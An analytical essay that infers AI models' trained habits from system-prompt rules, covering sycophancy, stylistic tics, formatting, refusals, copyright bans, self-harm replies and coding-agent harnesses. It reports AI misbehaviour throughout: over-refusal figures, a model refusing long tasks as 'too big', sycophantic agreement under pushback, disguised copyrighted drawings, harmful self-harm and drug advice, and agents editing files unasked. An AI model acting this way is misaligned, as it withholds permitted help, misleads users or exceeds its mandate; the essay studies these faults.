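Naming the phrase in the ban may have made it slightly more likely in some replies, as happened with a few of the forbidden words in Rana's experiment. That could explain occasional slips, but probably not a habit that became famous. However, nilenso gives no counts, so the strength of the habit is known only by reputation.

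Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured a kind of sycophancy broader than flattery. It sampled a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model judged whether the assistant had been willing to disagree, had kept to its position under pressure, and had praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

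These rates are based on whether Anthropic's grader judged Claude's agreement to be justified, whereas the Claude 4 rule covered the opening of a reply. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still have the more harmful habit of agreeing without justification. One of Anthropic's examples is telling someone, after hearing one side of a quarrel, that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

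The conversations also took place in Anthropic's apps, so the 9% reflects both the model and its system prompt. The figure dates from spring 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and its other current models.

Anthropic thinks Claude gives way because training has made it helpful and empathetic, and because it usually hears only one side of the story. For two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships, had Claude write two answers to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them against its written principles.

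Anthropic then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't claim the new data caused the improvement, because so much else changes between models. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have built this training if the problem came only from its prompt. Willison was probably right that the Claude 4 rule addressed a real tendency, and Breunig may well be right about why Anthropic acted when it did.

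### Stock phrases and punctuation

By November 2026 Anthropic was giving Claude much more detailed advice on prose. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to write plainly and avoid "mannered devices", including asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" framing, and sentences that use a colon to introduce a reveal. It also tells Claude to avoid phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat", and scare quotes around invented labels.

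The list suggests that Claude overuses some of the items on it, but not necessarily all of them. Many readers now treat em dashes and "not X, but Y" as signs of machine writing, so a company might discourage them even if its model used them no more than a good essayist does. The ban on "honest caveat" is stronger evidence of a habit, because few people would think to ban that phrase without having seen a model write it again and again. The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" in the same prompt is similar evidence.

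*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays that twelve models wrote without a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 per 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4 used 8.29, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so both Claude models were well above the average for the human essays but within their range.

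In a second experiment, Freeburg asked four models for essays with no style instructions, then with a ban on headings, lists and bold text, and finally with a ban on em dashes as well. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No ban | Formatting banned | Formatting and em dashes banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
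| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Without instructions, Opus 4.6 used em dashes nearly as often as DeepSeek V3, but it used none when told not to. Someone who used Opus 4.6 only in a product with such a rule wouldn't see the habit, but would still see GPT-4.1's under the same rule. How well a model obeys a rule therefore reveals little about how strong its habit is without the rule, at least when comparing models from different companies.

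The cause is less certain. Freeburg suggests that models learn to use dashes as dividers from Markdown, which formats plain text with symbols such as asterisks and hyphens, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. The comparison meant to show that the tendency exists before post-training is weak. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version produced none.

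The differences between companies are stronger evidence that post-training matters. Companies probably train their models on broadly similar web text, yet the models' rates range from zero to more than 10 per 1,000 words. OpenAI's rate fell from 10.62 with GPT-4.1 to 1.43 with GPT-5.4, so a developer can evidently change the habit between models.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared how often three sizes of Claude model and human writers used "not X, but Y" and closely related constructions in seven genres. (Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect.) In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the genre closest to ordinary chat, the models used them 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The other five genres showed no significant difference. Boggia calls the speech and informal-answer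 results only suggestive, because neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once.

The counting method may also distort the comparison. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector against human judgement, 82% of its hits in model-written text were real examples, but only 17% of its hits in human text were. If the English version makes errors at the same rates, the figures for speeches fall to about 2.5 for people and 27 for the models, more than a tenfold difference. For informal answers, the figures become nearly equal, at about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for the models. The correction is rough, but with or without it, Claude doesn't overuse the construction in the kind of writing people mostly see in a chat app. Anthropic's rule may be aimed at longer and more persuasive writing, or at a habit that is stronger in Opus 5 than in the models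 Boggia tested.

Boggia attributes the overuse partly to promotional writing on the web, but mainly to raters who prefer answers that sound confident and emphatic. This is an inference, because Boggia did not compare models before and after post-training. Juzek and Ward (2025) made that comparison for single words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave two versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more often than the base version, it also used 813 significantly more often than the human authors did.

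Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters could have caused this. They built 30 pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content, but one abstract in each pair had many more of the suspect words. Most of the raters were in Africa, since AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favored the version with more of the suspect words.

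That is close to the invented 52% preference for "Certainly" in the earlier example, where full optimisation turned a barely visible preference into a habit affecting most replies. The abstracts differed in many words at once, though, so the preference for any one word was presumably smaller. Raters even seemed to dislike "nuanced", perhaps because it stood out. When the wordier version contained it, that version won only 46.6% of the time.

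Experiments support each link between raters' preferences and a model's habits for ordinary vocabulary, but only in one small and fairly old model. The evidence that post-training sets the rate of em dashes is indirect, and explanations for "not X, but Y" are mostly conjecture. None of these researchers counted phrases such as "honest caveat", so the case that Claude overuses them rests on how odd the rule is.

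### Bullet points and length

Anthropic's rules against lists are older than its advice on dashes. In the Claude 4 prompt, it told the model not to "use lists in chit chat" and to write reports, explanations and technical documentation in prose unless the user asked for a list. According to Breunig's comparison of later prompts, Anthropic still required prose without bullets in reports and explanations for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it allowed lists wherever they help with clarity, but asked for no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because formatting makes them feel too formal.

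Anthropic's reason for the rule on lists in the Fable 5.1 prompt is tone, which would apply whatever habits a model had learned in training. The rule could therefore be a decision about how the product should feel. Willison, however, read the Claude 4 version as a sign that language models have a strong tendency to write lists.

There is direct evidence that Willison was right about one of the Claude 4 models. In Freeburg's essays without a system prompt, Sonnet 4 used 6.15 headings, bullets and similar features per 1,000 words, although nobody had asked for any. GPT-4.1 was about the same, at 6.27. When Freeburg asked for plain paragraphs, eleven of the twelve models stopped completely and the other nearly did. Developers can therefore control the habit easily with a prompt.

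The later rules are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 used only 0.96 formatting features per 1,000 words without any instruction, yet Anthropic gave Fable 5, a newer model, a set of rules against lists. Fable 5 may format more heavily than Opus 4.6, and models may format chats more than essays. Or Anthropic may have kept the rules because it still wanted plain prose, whether or not the new model needed them.

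Raters are a likely source of the original habit. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer was structured, for example with a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test on pairs that differed mainly in structure, graders preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

The reward models' choices matched people's more closely on structure than on any other feature tested, so their choices on structure at least partly reflected what people like. A person comparing two answers may reasonably choose the one with a list but still find it tiresome when every answer has one.

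A reward model can pick up such a preference from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a reward model that initially had almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time. When researchers made 0.7% of the training data favour lists, the figure rose to 77.5%. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers mislabelled 0.7% of training pairs to favour bold text and 1.4% to favour lists. A standard reward model then chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Their corrected training method brought both figures close to 50%, so a developer who knows about the bias can remove much of it.

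According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), many reward models still tend to favour longer answers, rich formatting, emojis and lists, and they turn a mild imbalance in the data into a strong link between length and reward, although some recent ones are much more resistant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and score of 0.27 and 0.37 for two reward models, the first of which it describes as trained to have no length bias. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

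These experiments show that ordinary preference data can make models more likely to use lists and write long answers. We can't conclude from them that this happened to Claude, because the major companies don't disclose the details of this training, as Juzek and Ward complain. Anthropic has, however, openly called the wordiness of Opus 4.7 a "notable behavioral quirk" and changed a system prompt to reduce it.

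### When the patch causes the habit

Breunig considers Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because they "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", squeezing curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why.

This could happen if training had taught the model to organise its material as separate points. A ban on bullets removes the symbols but leaves the points separate, without the white space that made them readable or the sentences that would connect them. The clipped paragraphs would then have two causes, the trained habit and the ban. Someone who saw only the paragraphs might conclude that training had made Claude curt, when without the ban it would have written a list.

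Breunig also thinks that the newer Claude models follow instructions more closely than earlier ones, and that old instructions can therefore give worse results. If so, a ban that did little harm to an older model could distort the writing of a newer one.

But he gives no counts or comparisons, and another instruction in the prompt could explain the style. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise", which could produce compressed prose even if the prompt never mentioned bullets. The style might also come from training alone, in which case it would appear through the API without any system prompt.

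Under a formatting ban, em dashes became rarer in eight of the twelve models Freeburg tested and rose only slightly in two. The two Llama models used none with or without the ban. These figures also give some reason to doubt that a ban always pushes structure into the prose, since one might expect that to produce more em dashes. But em dashes are only one sign of such a shift, and Freeburg didn't measure how clipped the sentences were.

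By 9 November 2026 Anthropic had relaxed the list rule for Opus 5 as well, and the paragraph on mannered devices told Claude to prefer "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing". If Breunig is right, that line partly corrects the effects of an earlier prompt rule. Anthropic would still have written it in response to something Claude did, but it would be a mistake to attribute that behaviour to a trained taste for compression.

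## What do rules about refusals and sensitive subjects show?

If a developer tells a model to refuse more requests, people usually infer that training left it too compliant, and if the developer tells it to refuse fewer, they infer that training left it too cautious.

Many system prompts contain both rules to refuse certain requests and rules against refusing too readily. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic banned malicious code but also told the model to assume that an ambiguous request has a legal and legitimate purpose. Willison took the second instruction as an attempt to make Claude less overcautious.

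A model can be too compliant and too cautious at once, so the two rules don't contradict each other. In a test of Claude Code that Anthropic reported in June 2026, each model received 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each request was repeated ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 97.3% of the acceptable ones. Mythos 5 did better on both, refusing 90.3% of the malicious requests and helping with 99.6% of the acceptable ones.

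More often, though, a model that refuses more malicious requests also refuses more harmless ones (over-refusal). Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.2% of the malicious requests in the same test, more than Mythos 5, but helped with only 94.8% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. A developer who has just made a model stricter therefore has reason to expect over-refusal, and may write a rule against it before anyone complains.

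### Song lyrics and cartoon characters

In the Fable 5.1 prompt, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. Once Claude declines such a request, it must also decline narrower versions for the rest of the conversation. The prompt extends the ban to pictures that Claude draws with code. Claude may not draw a known character, mascot or brand figure in any pose or style.

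Willison doubted it was a coincidence that these rules appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic. CADE Project's *Music publishers sue Anthropic over use of copyrighted lyrics in AI training* reports that 35 publishers, including Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, filed the suit on 28 August. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) puts the filing late that night, a Friday. Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026) followed on Monday, and Fortune (2026) covered the case on Tuesday, the date of the new prompt.

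The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so a new prompt was due that day with or without a lawsuit. The legal threat was also much older. *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics* (Brittain, Reuters) reports on a suit that Universal Music and two other publishers brought in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) describes another from January 2026.

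Anthropic had banned lyrics before. The leaked instructions for Claude 4's search tool, which Willison quoted in May 2025, told the model never to reproduce lyrics in any form and never to admit to copyright infringement, even if accused. They gave "legal compliance" as a reason for the limits on copying. The new lawsuit may have led Anthropic to put the ban in its core prompt, but the company's concern began earlier.

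The older instructions mainly covered text that Claude finds on web pages. The September rule also covers chats without web search, where any lyrics Claude produces must come from the user or from its training, so the rule has more to do with training than the older ban did.

A legal motive for the ban on lyrics is compatible with Claude reciting them. The publishers allege that Anthropic copied songs to train Claude, which no prompt can undo, and that Claude can reproduce protected lyrics in its answers, which a prompt can reduce. A ban would be pointless if Claude couldn't recite any lyrics. Large language models can memorise text that recurs in their training data, and the words of popular songs appear on many websites, so most people who know this would expect Claude to remember some lyrics before reading any rule.

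But the rule doesn't show that Claude recites lyrics unusually often. A company being sued by dozens of music publishers would want the same ban even if its model recited lyrics only once in 100,000 requests, since a single case could be used as evidence. This is why the invented example earlier assigned a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to rules that lawyers would want anyway. The wording also suggests that lawyers shaped the rule. Anthropic lets Claude quote lyrics and poems first published before 1929, a cut-off that makes sense as a cautious reading of copyright law but doesn't match any boundary in what a model remembers.

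Some details of the two rules are more informative than the bans themselves. Anthropic says the ban on lyrics still applies when a user pastes in a song line by line and claims to have written it. Users had probably tried this, or at least a tester had thought of it. If it had worked, Claude had given in to persistence or believed a false story, which is a different kind of over-compliance from offering lyrics freely.

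Anthropic tells Claude not to substitute "alternative" elements in a picture that still produce the same recognisable image, and not to describe a drawing as original if it includes a known character. These rules are oddly precise, so Claude had probably declined to draw a character and then drawn a thinly disguised one. But a model disguises a character only if it already has a reason not to draw it, so the behaviour could have come from an earlier draft of the rule.

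Willison suggests another reason for the ban on characters. Anthropic doesn't offer a specialised image generator, but he wonders whether Fable now draws well enough with code for copyright to matter. If so, training improved Claude's drawing, but Claude may have been just as willing to draw famous characters when the results were unrecognisable.

Willison also tried one of the prompt's examples, a request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declined in nearly the same words as the prompt's sample answer and drew the same skateboarding axolotl instead. This shows that Claude follows the example when a user makes the same request, but not what Claude would have drawn without the rule.

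The best reason to suspect something specific to Fable 5.1 is that the Opus 5 prompt lacks the rules on lyrics and characters, even after Anthropic revised it on 30 October and 9 November 2026. The publishers' lawsuit concerns Claude as a whole, so a purely legal motive should have applied to both models. Fable 5.1 may remember more text or draw better than Opus 5, but Anthropic could also be restricting Opus 5 through text it doesn't publish. Both prompts list an "ip_reminder" (presumably for intellectual property) among the messages that Anthropic may send mid-conversation.

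### Rules that ask for fewer refusals

In both of those Opus 5 prompts, Anthropic states that "Claude defaults to helping" and should decline only when helping would create a concrete risk of serious harm, not when a request is "merely edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable." The obvious reading is that Opus 5 had been refusing such requests.

Anthropic tests for over-refusal with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It also runs the long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm described earlier. The table gives the results of both tests from the card Anthropic published on 1 September 2026. Anthropic ran the API tests without a system prompt.

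| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Appropriate in self-harm conversations, API | Appropriate in self-harm conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 60% | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 69% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 63% | 90% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 58% | 100% |

Opus 5 refused about one in 1,100 harmless requests through the API, which Anthropic described as among the lowest rates of any recent model. On claude.ai it refused about one in 210, five times as many. All four models refused more there, so most of the overcaution seems to come from the instructions and filters in Anthropic's app. For instance, Anthropic tells Opus 5 in its prompt that shorter replies are safer when a conversation "feels risky or off", which could easily make a model too wary.

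The instruction to help by default may therefore be meant to offset other lines in the same prompt. If Anthropic added it after these tests, the higher refusal rate on claude.ai is a plausible reason. If it was already there, Opus 5 would presumably have refused even more without it. Either way, these figures are little evidence that training made Opus 5 overcautious.

However, the test may miss the relevant refusals. Its requests are sensitive but acceptable, and perhaps few are edgy or playful. Another of Anthropic's tests shows that a model can do well on one kind of request and badly on another. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused political requests more often than other recent models, mainly when users wanted a one-sided essay or a direct opinion. Most of these refusals were partial. For example, Claude might write a short outline followed by counterarguments. Anthropic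 ran that test with its public prompt, so the results don't separate the effects of the prompt from those of training.

Anthropic told Claude 4 that if it would not help with something, it should not say why or what the request could lead to, because this comes across as "preachy and annoying". The rule is meant to change how the model words its refusals, not to reduce how often it refuses. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 refused only 0.05% of harmless requests (±0.07 points), and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% (±0.09 points). These low rates don't show that the rule was unnecessary, because they don't measure how preachy the refusals were.

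But the rule concerns how Claude refuses, so it isn't evidence that Claude refused too much. It is fairly good evidence that Claude moralised when it refused. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 97.27% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, so it had many opportunities to lecture people. Anthropic's stated reason for the rule also describes how the explanations come across to readers, which suggests that someone had read some of Claude's.

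Anthropic still tells Claude not to lecture. In the November 2026 version of the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to be warm if it has to decline to fill out someone's ballot, and adds, "It doesn't lecture." The habit of lecturing may have lasted through several generations of Claude, or Anthropic may just remember how much users disliked it.

A rule that resembles a ban on lecturing can have a different purpose. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to explain which cues led it to refuse a request on child-safety grounds, because the explanation would teach people how to reword the request. Any developer worried about determined abusers might write such a rule, even for a model that had never lectured anyone.

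### Replies about suicide and self-harm

Developers sometimes say outright that they wrote a rule to correct a fault. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at replying to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. It said the new claude.ai prompt had largely fixed this, raising the model's score from 58% to 96%.

The fault barely appeared in short exchanges. When the test was a single message that might indicate risk, Fable 5 gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time without a system prompt and 99.95% with one. It did badly only in longer conversations, where a simulated user follows a plan to draw the model into a mistake. One bad reply fails the whole conversation, so 58% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users got good answers.

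Fable 5 scored 12 points below Mythos Preview, but the margins of error on the two scores are 14 and 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's case for a decline also rests on experts who read the conversations. They found that Fable 5 more often suggested physical substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and suggested kinds they hadn't seen before, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. It also volunteered diagnoses, including depression.

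The prompt for Fable 5.1 has corresponding rules. Anthropic tells Claude not to suggest substitutes that imitate self-harm, including drawing red lines on skin, and not to frame someone's experience as "depression" unless the person raises the label first. The November prompt for Opus 5 has only more general versions. It rules out techniques based on pain or discomfort but doesn't mention red lines, and it says that Claude cannot diagnose anyone but doesn't mention depression. When a rule's wording matches a documented fault this closely, and a sister model's prompt lacks that wording, the rule was very likely added to correct that fault.

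The September card similarly reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm is a useful way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Before launch, Anthropic added a line to the claude.ai prompt telling Claude not to say that self-harm works, even when the user says so first. This only partly helped. Fable 5 had the same fault, which therefore persisted through one round of training and at least two revisions of the prompt.

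According to the same card, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt was less likely than its predecessor to suggest physical substitutes, and it didn't promise that calls to crisis lines would stay confidential. Anthropic kept its rules against both behaviours anyway. They appear in the same section of the Fable 5.1 prompt as the new line about coping, and a reader can't tell from the wording that the model now needs the new line more than the older rules.

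These disclosures confirm most of the inference from a rule to a trained habit, because Anthropic saw the behaviour in a particular model without any system prompt. Anthropic doesn't identify which part of training was responsible. The evidence is also slightly out of date, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic upgraded both models on 9 November.

### Precaution or repair?

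Developers often write safety rules before anything has gone wrong because waiting is too risky. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten cases in that time. When the harm is serious and the rule causes only a few unnecessary refusals, writing the rule makes sense even if no test has found a problem.

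The Opus 5 prompt has a likely example. When a user asks about medicine for a child, Anthropic tells Claude to check the product's label and never give a dose from memory. Anthropic's reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. That reason would justify the rule even for a model that nearly always got the dose right, so the rule is weak evidence that Opus 5 often gets it wrong.

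A safety rule may also repeat something that training already does well. Anthropic says it uses both training and the system prompt to shape Claude's behaviour in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rule in the prompt therefore doesn't imply that the training failed.

A rule's subject is a poor guide to whether it was written as a precaution or to correct something a model was already doing. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, like earlier models, was giving specific advice on using illegal drugs when it judged that the user would take them anyway. Before release, Anthropic updated Fable 5's prompt to rule out doses, timing and combinations, a ban that looks like one any cautious company would write from the start.

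In September, Anthropic described a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection and then explained how to make the injection safer. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests across all subjects. Opus 5 scored higher, and most of the difference came from requests about illegal drugs. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.5%.

Willison noted in September that the Fable 5.1 prompt had a new paragraph on drugs, but Anthropic had described the same restriction three months earlier. A prompt diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions, can therefore make an old fix look like a response to something recent.

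Anthropic's rules on child safety are harder to interpret. They are among the most forceful in the prompt, and every major developer would want something like them. Without any prompt, Fable 5 scored 100% on single harmful requests about children, which suggests the rules are a precaution. In longer conversations, however, it scored 88% without the prompt, compared with 96% on claude.ai.

Reviewers also noticed that when a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, Mythos 5 gave examples of the language abusers use. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to describe such behaviour in general terms, with at most a few illustrative phrases. The Opus 5 prompt has most of the other child-safety rules but not this one. So although the general ban is probably a precaution, Anthropic probably added this line to correct the kind of answer reviewers had noticed.

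The clearest sign that a rule was written to repair a fault in the model is the developer's own report of that fault, especially if the developer published the report before or alongside the rule and tested the model without a system prompt. Without such a report, readers must rely on the same signs as for other rules, such as exact wording and absence from a sister model's prompt. If the only reason given for a rule is how bad the harm would be, the rule is more likely to be a precaution than a repair.

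For some rules, it will remain uncertain whether they correct a fault the developer observed or guard against one it anticipated. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to stop contributing to a weapons design even if a summary of an earlier session shows that it already helped, and not to let an emotional appeal reverse a correct refusal. These details look like lessons from particular conversations, but a good tester could also have thought of them in advance. System cards can settle the question only for faults that a developer looked for, found and chose to disclose, so readers can easily mistake a fix for an undisclosed fault for a precaution.

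## Which rules come from product design or from other instructions?

A lawsuit, a competitor's scandal or an ordinary decision about how a product should work can lead a developer to write a rule that the model hardly needs. The clearest examples come from coding agents, because outsiders can see much of what surrounds the model. Breunig (2026), in *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, calls this the harness, meaning the code, tools and prompts that turn a model into an agent. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) says coding agents' prompts reveal the "priorities, values, and scars" of each product. Only the scars are signs that something went wrong, and the harness, rather than the model, may have caused some of them.

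In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz suggest that such repairs are the smaller part of their work at Cursor, which spends weeks adapting its harness to a new model before launch. Much of this work fits the harness to the model's strengths, and they only sometimes find what they call genuine quirks. One model, for example, began to refuse work as its conversation grew long, saying the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced this "context anxiety" by adjusting the prompt.

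### Product preferences

Cursor tells its models that users love messages organised under second- and third-level headings. It also tells them never to use top-level headings, because users find those overwhelming. nilenso guesses that these instructions came from user feedback or testing, which is plausible because Cursor collects a lot of feedback and runs a lot of tests. According to Heule and Katz, the company gives different users different versions of the harness and measures how much of the agent's code they keep. It also has a language model judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz's examples don't include headings, though.

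The models must sometimes use top-level headings, or Cursor's rule against them would do nothing. But these headings are normal in documents and only look too big in a chat, so a model with ordinary habits could still need the rule. Cursor also asks for headings in the same line of its prompt, which probably makes the models use more headings.

OpenAI and Google give their agents opposite instructions about tests, the short programs that check whether other code works. OpenAI tells Codex not to add tests to a codebase that has none. Google tells Gemini CLI, its agent for the command line, that adding a feature or fixing a bug includes adding tests. If both rules were written to correct trained habits, they would imply that OpenAI's models write too many tests and Google's too few.

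That could be true, but OpenAI's other instructions suggest a product preference. When Codex runs in a mode where it can't ask the user for approval, OpenAI lets it add tests even to a project that has none, as long as it removes them before it finishes. The model is the same in both modes, so the difference must come from what OpenAI wants in each. An agent working alone needs a way to check its work, while a person reviewing its changes may not want unfamiliar test files. OpenAI also recommends that other developers prompt its Codex model to add tests when a program's behaviour changes.

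Google's preference seems to have grown stronger. In June 2025, according to *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, a copy Willison posted under the username simonw, Google only suggested writing tests where relevant, as a way for the agent to check itself. Google may have added the firmer line because it valued tests more by then, or because Gemini was skipping them.

Some rules correct behaviour that suits one product but not another. OpenAI tells Codex that the user is working on the same computer, so the agent needn't show the full contents of large files or tell the user to save them. nilenso thinks the model has a deeply trained habit of behaving as if it were still in ChatGPT, where people have to copy code out of the chat. But a model that hasn't been told where it is running might sensibly give the same advice, and telling it that the user is on the same computer might be enough to change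 the behaviour.

### Rules that correct other instructions

An instruction can cause a fault that looks like a trained habit. In its guide for developers, OpenAI warns that asking its Codex model for an upfront plan or status updates can make it stop before the work is done. A developer who noticed this might add a rule telling the model to keep going until it has finished. Readers of that rule would suspect that training had made the model stop early, when the developer could have fixed the problem by deleting the original request.

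Cursor's rule about "HIGH-VERBOSITY code" probably has a similar history. Cursor tells the model to write such code even if someone has asked it to communicate concisely. nilenso suggests that the model otherwise applies a request for short messages to its code too. If so, the model writes terse code only when someone asks for brevity, and Cursor's rule limits that request to its messages.

This explanation fits what both companies report about OpenAI's models. Heule and Katz find that they follow instructions more literally than Claude does, and a model that takes "be concise" literally may apply it to everything it writes. OpenAI tells programmers that GPT-5 follows instructions better than earlier models but can struggle with vague or conflicting ones, particularly in the files where Cursor's users write their own rules.

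The terse code could also come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* gives developers a sample prompt with instructions to write readable code, use clear names and avoid "code-golf" (making a program as short as possible). The instruction against code-golf suggests that GPT-5 sometimes writes cramped code even when nobody asks for brevity. If it does so just as often without such a request as with one, nilenso's explanation is wrong.

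The rule that a GPT model in Cursor should call its changes "edits" instead of "patches" is harder to assign to one cause. nilenso blames the instructions for the apply_patch tool, which repeat the word. Heule and Katz provide some support for this. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace strings of text, and Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. The word should therefore appear constantly only in the input to OpenAI's models, which fits nilenso's suspicion that Cursor's other models don't get the rule. But a model that handled patches throughout its training could have learned the word there. Cursor could find out by renaming the tool and removing "patch" from its instructions. If the model still used the word, the prompt would not be the main cause.

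Google tells Gemini CLI never to talk to the user through code comments. nilenso offers two explanations based on training. The model may be using comments to reason, or it may have learned from tutorials in which a teacher explains the code to a reader. A third possibility is that the prompt's limits on chat contribute to the habit. In the June 2025 version, Google also asks for fewer than three lines of text per reply where practical, and forbids summaries of changes unless the user wants one. If training taught the model to explain its changes, it may put some explanations in the code because it has little room for them in the chat. This is also a conjecture, but anyone could test it by removing the limits on chat and counting the comments.

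Users also add their own corrections. In a comment below the copy of that prompt, one user described asking Gemini CLI to read a mail file. The agent used very basic commands instead of trying an existing mail program, and the user blamed Google's rule against assuming that a software library is available. The user then wrote an instruction file to make the agent freer and more creative. This is only one anecdote, with no comparison run, but someone who saw only the instruction file might conclude that training, rather than Google's rule, had made Gemini timid.

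### Text written for another model

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost the same prompt, so it may have written some of the rules for only one of the models. The invented example of an ordinary style rule, where seeing the rule raises the chance of the quirk from 20% to 60%, assumed that each model had its own prompt.

Suppose instead that one prompt serves two models, and the developer writes the rule 30% of the time if either model has the quirk and 5% of the time if neither does. If the models' quirks are independent, the rule makes it 77% likely that at least one model has the quirk, but only 43% likely for each model. With three models, the probability for each falls to 35%. In practice, a developer's models share much of their training, and so probably many of their quirks. If they always had the same quirks, the probability for each would return to 60%.

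A developer can also add a rule to the prompts of older models, as Anthropic did with the Opus 4.5 rule on insults that Willison noted. Anthropic may have decided to deal with an old habit, or it may have changed its mind about how Claude should respond to abuse. The edit doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 had just developed a habit of apologising, since Anthropic had already released both.

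Prompts for new models often begin as prompts for old ones. Heule and Katz report that when Cursor gets early access to a model, it starts from the harness of the closest existing model, then runs tests, has employees use the agent, and fixes what goes wrong. This testing should reveal most of the missing rules, but it is less likely to reveal rules the new model doesn't need, because an unnecessary rule often does no visible harm. OpenAI advises developers to make larger changes when they start from a prompt tuned for other models, so it evidently expects some of the old text to work poorly with the new one.

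Google's Gemini CLI shows why comparing two models' prompts can mislead. In February 2026, *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) introduced a new prompt for the Gemini 3 family and kept the old text for earlier models such as Gemini 2.5. The new prompt distinguishes requests for analysis from requests for action, so that the agent doesn't change files when someone only asks a question. A reader might infer that Gemini 3 makes unrequested changes more often than Gemini 2.5 does.

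But Google deliberately left the older models' prompt unchanged, so the difference between the prompts isn't evidence that the models differ. In the June 2025 prompt, Google had already told the agent to explain first when someone asks how to do something. The behaviour is real in at least Gemini 3, since the same code change added tests for it, and a colleague who ran them on a draft of the change reported that Gemini 3 didn't seem to pass every time.

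### When the prompt causes the behaviour

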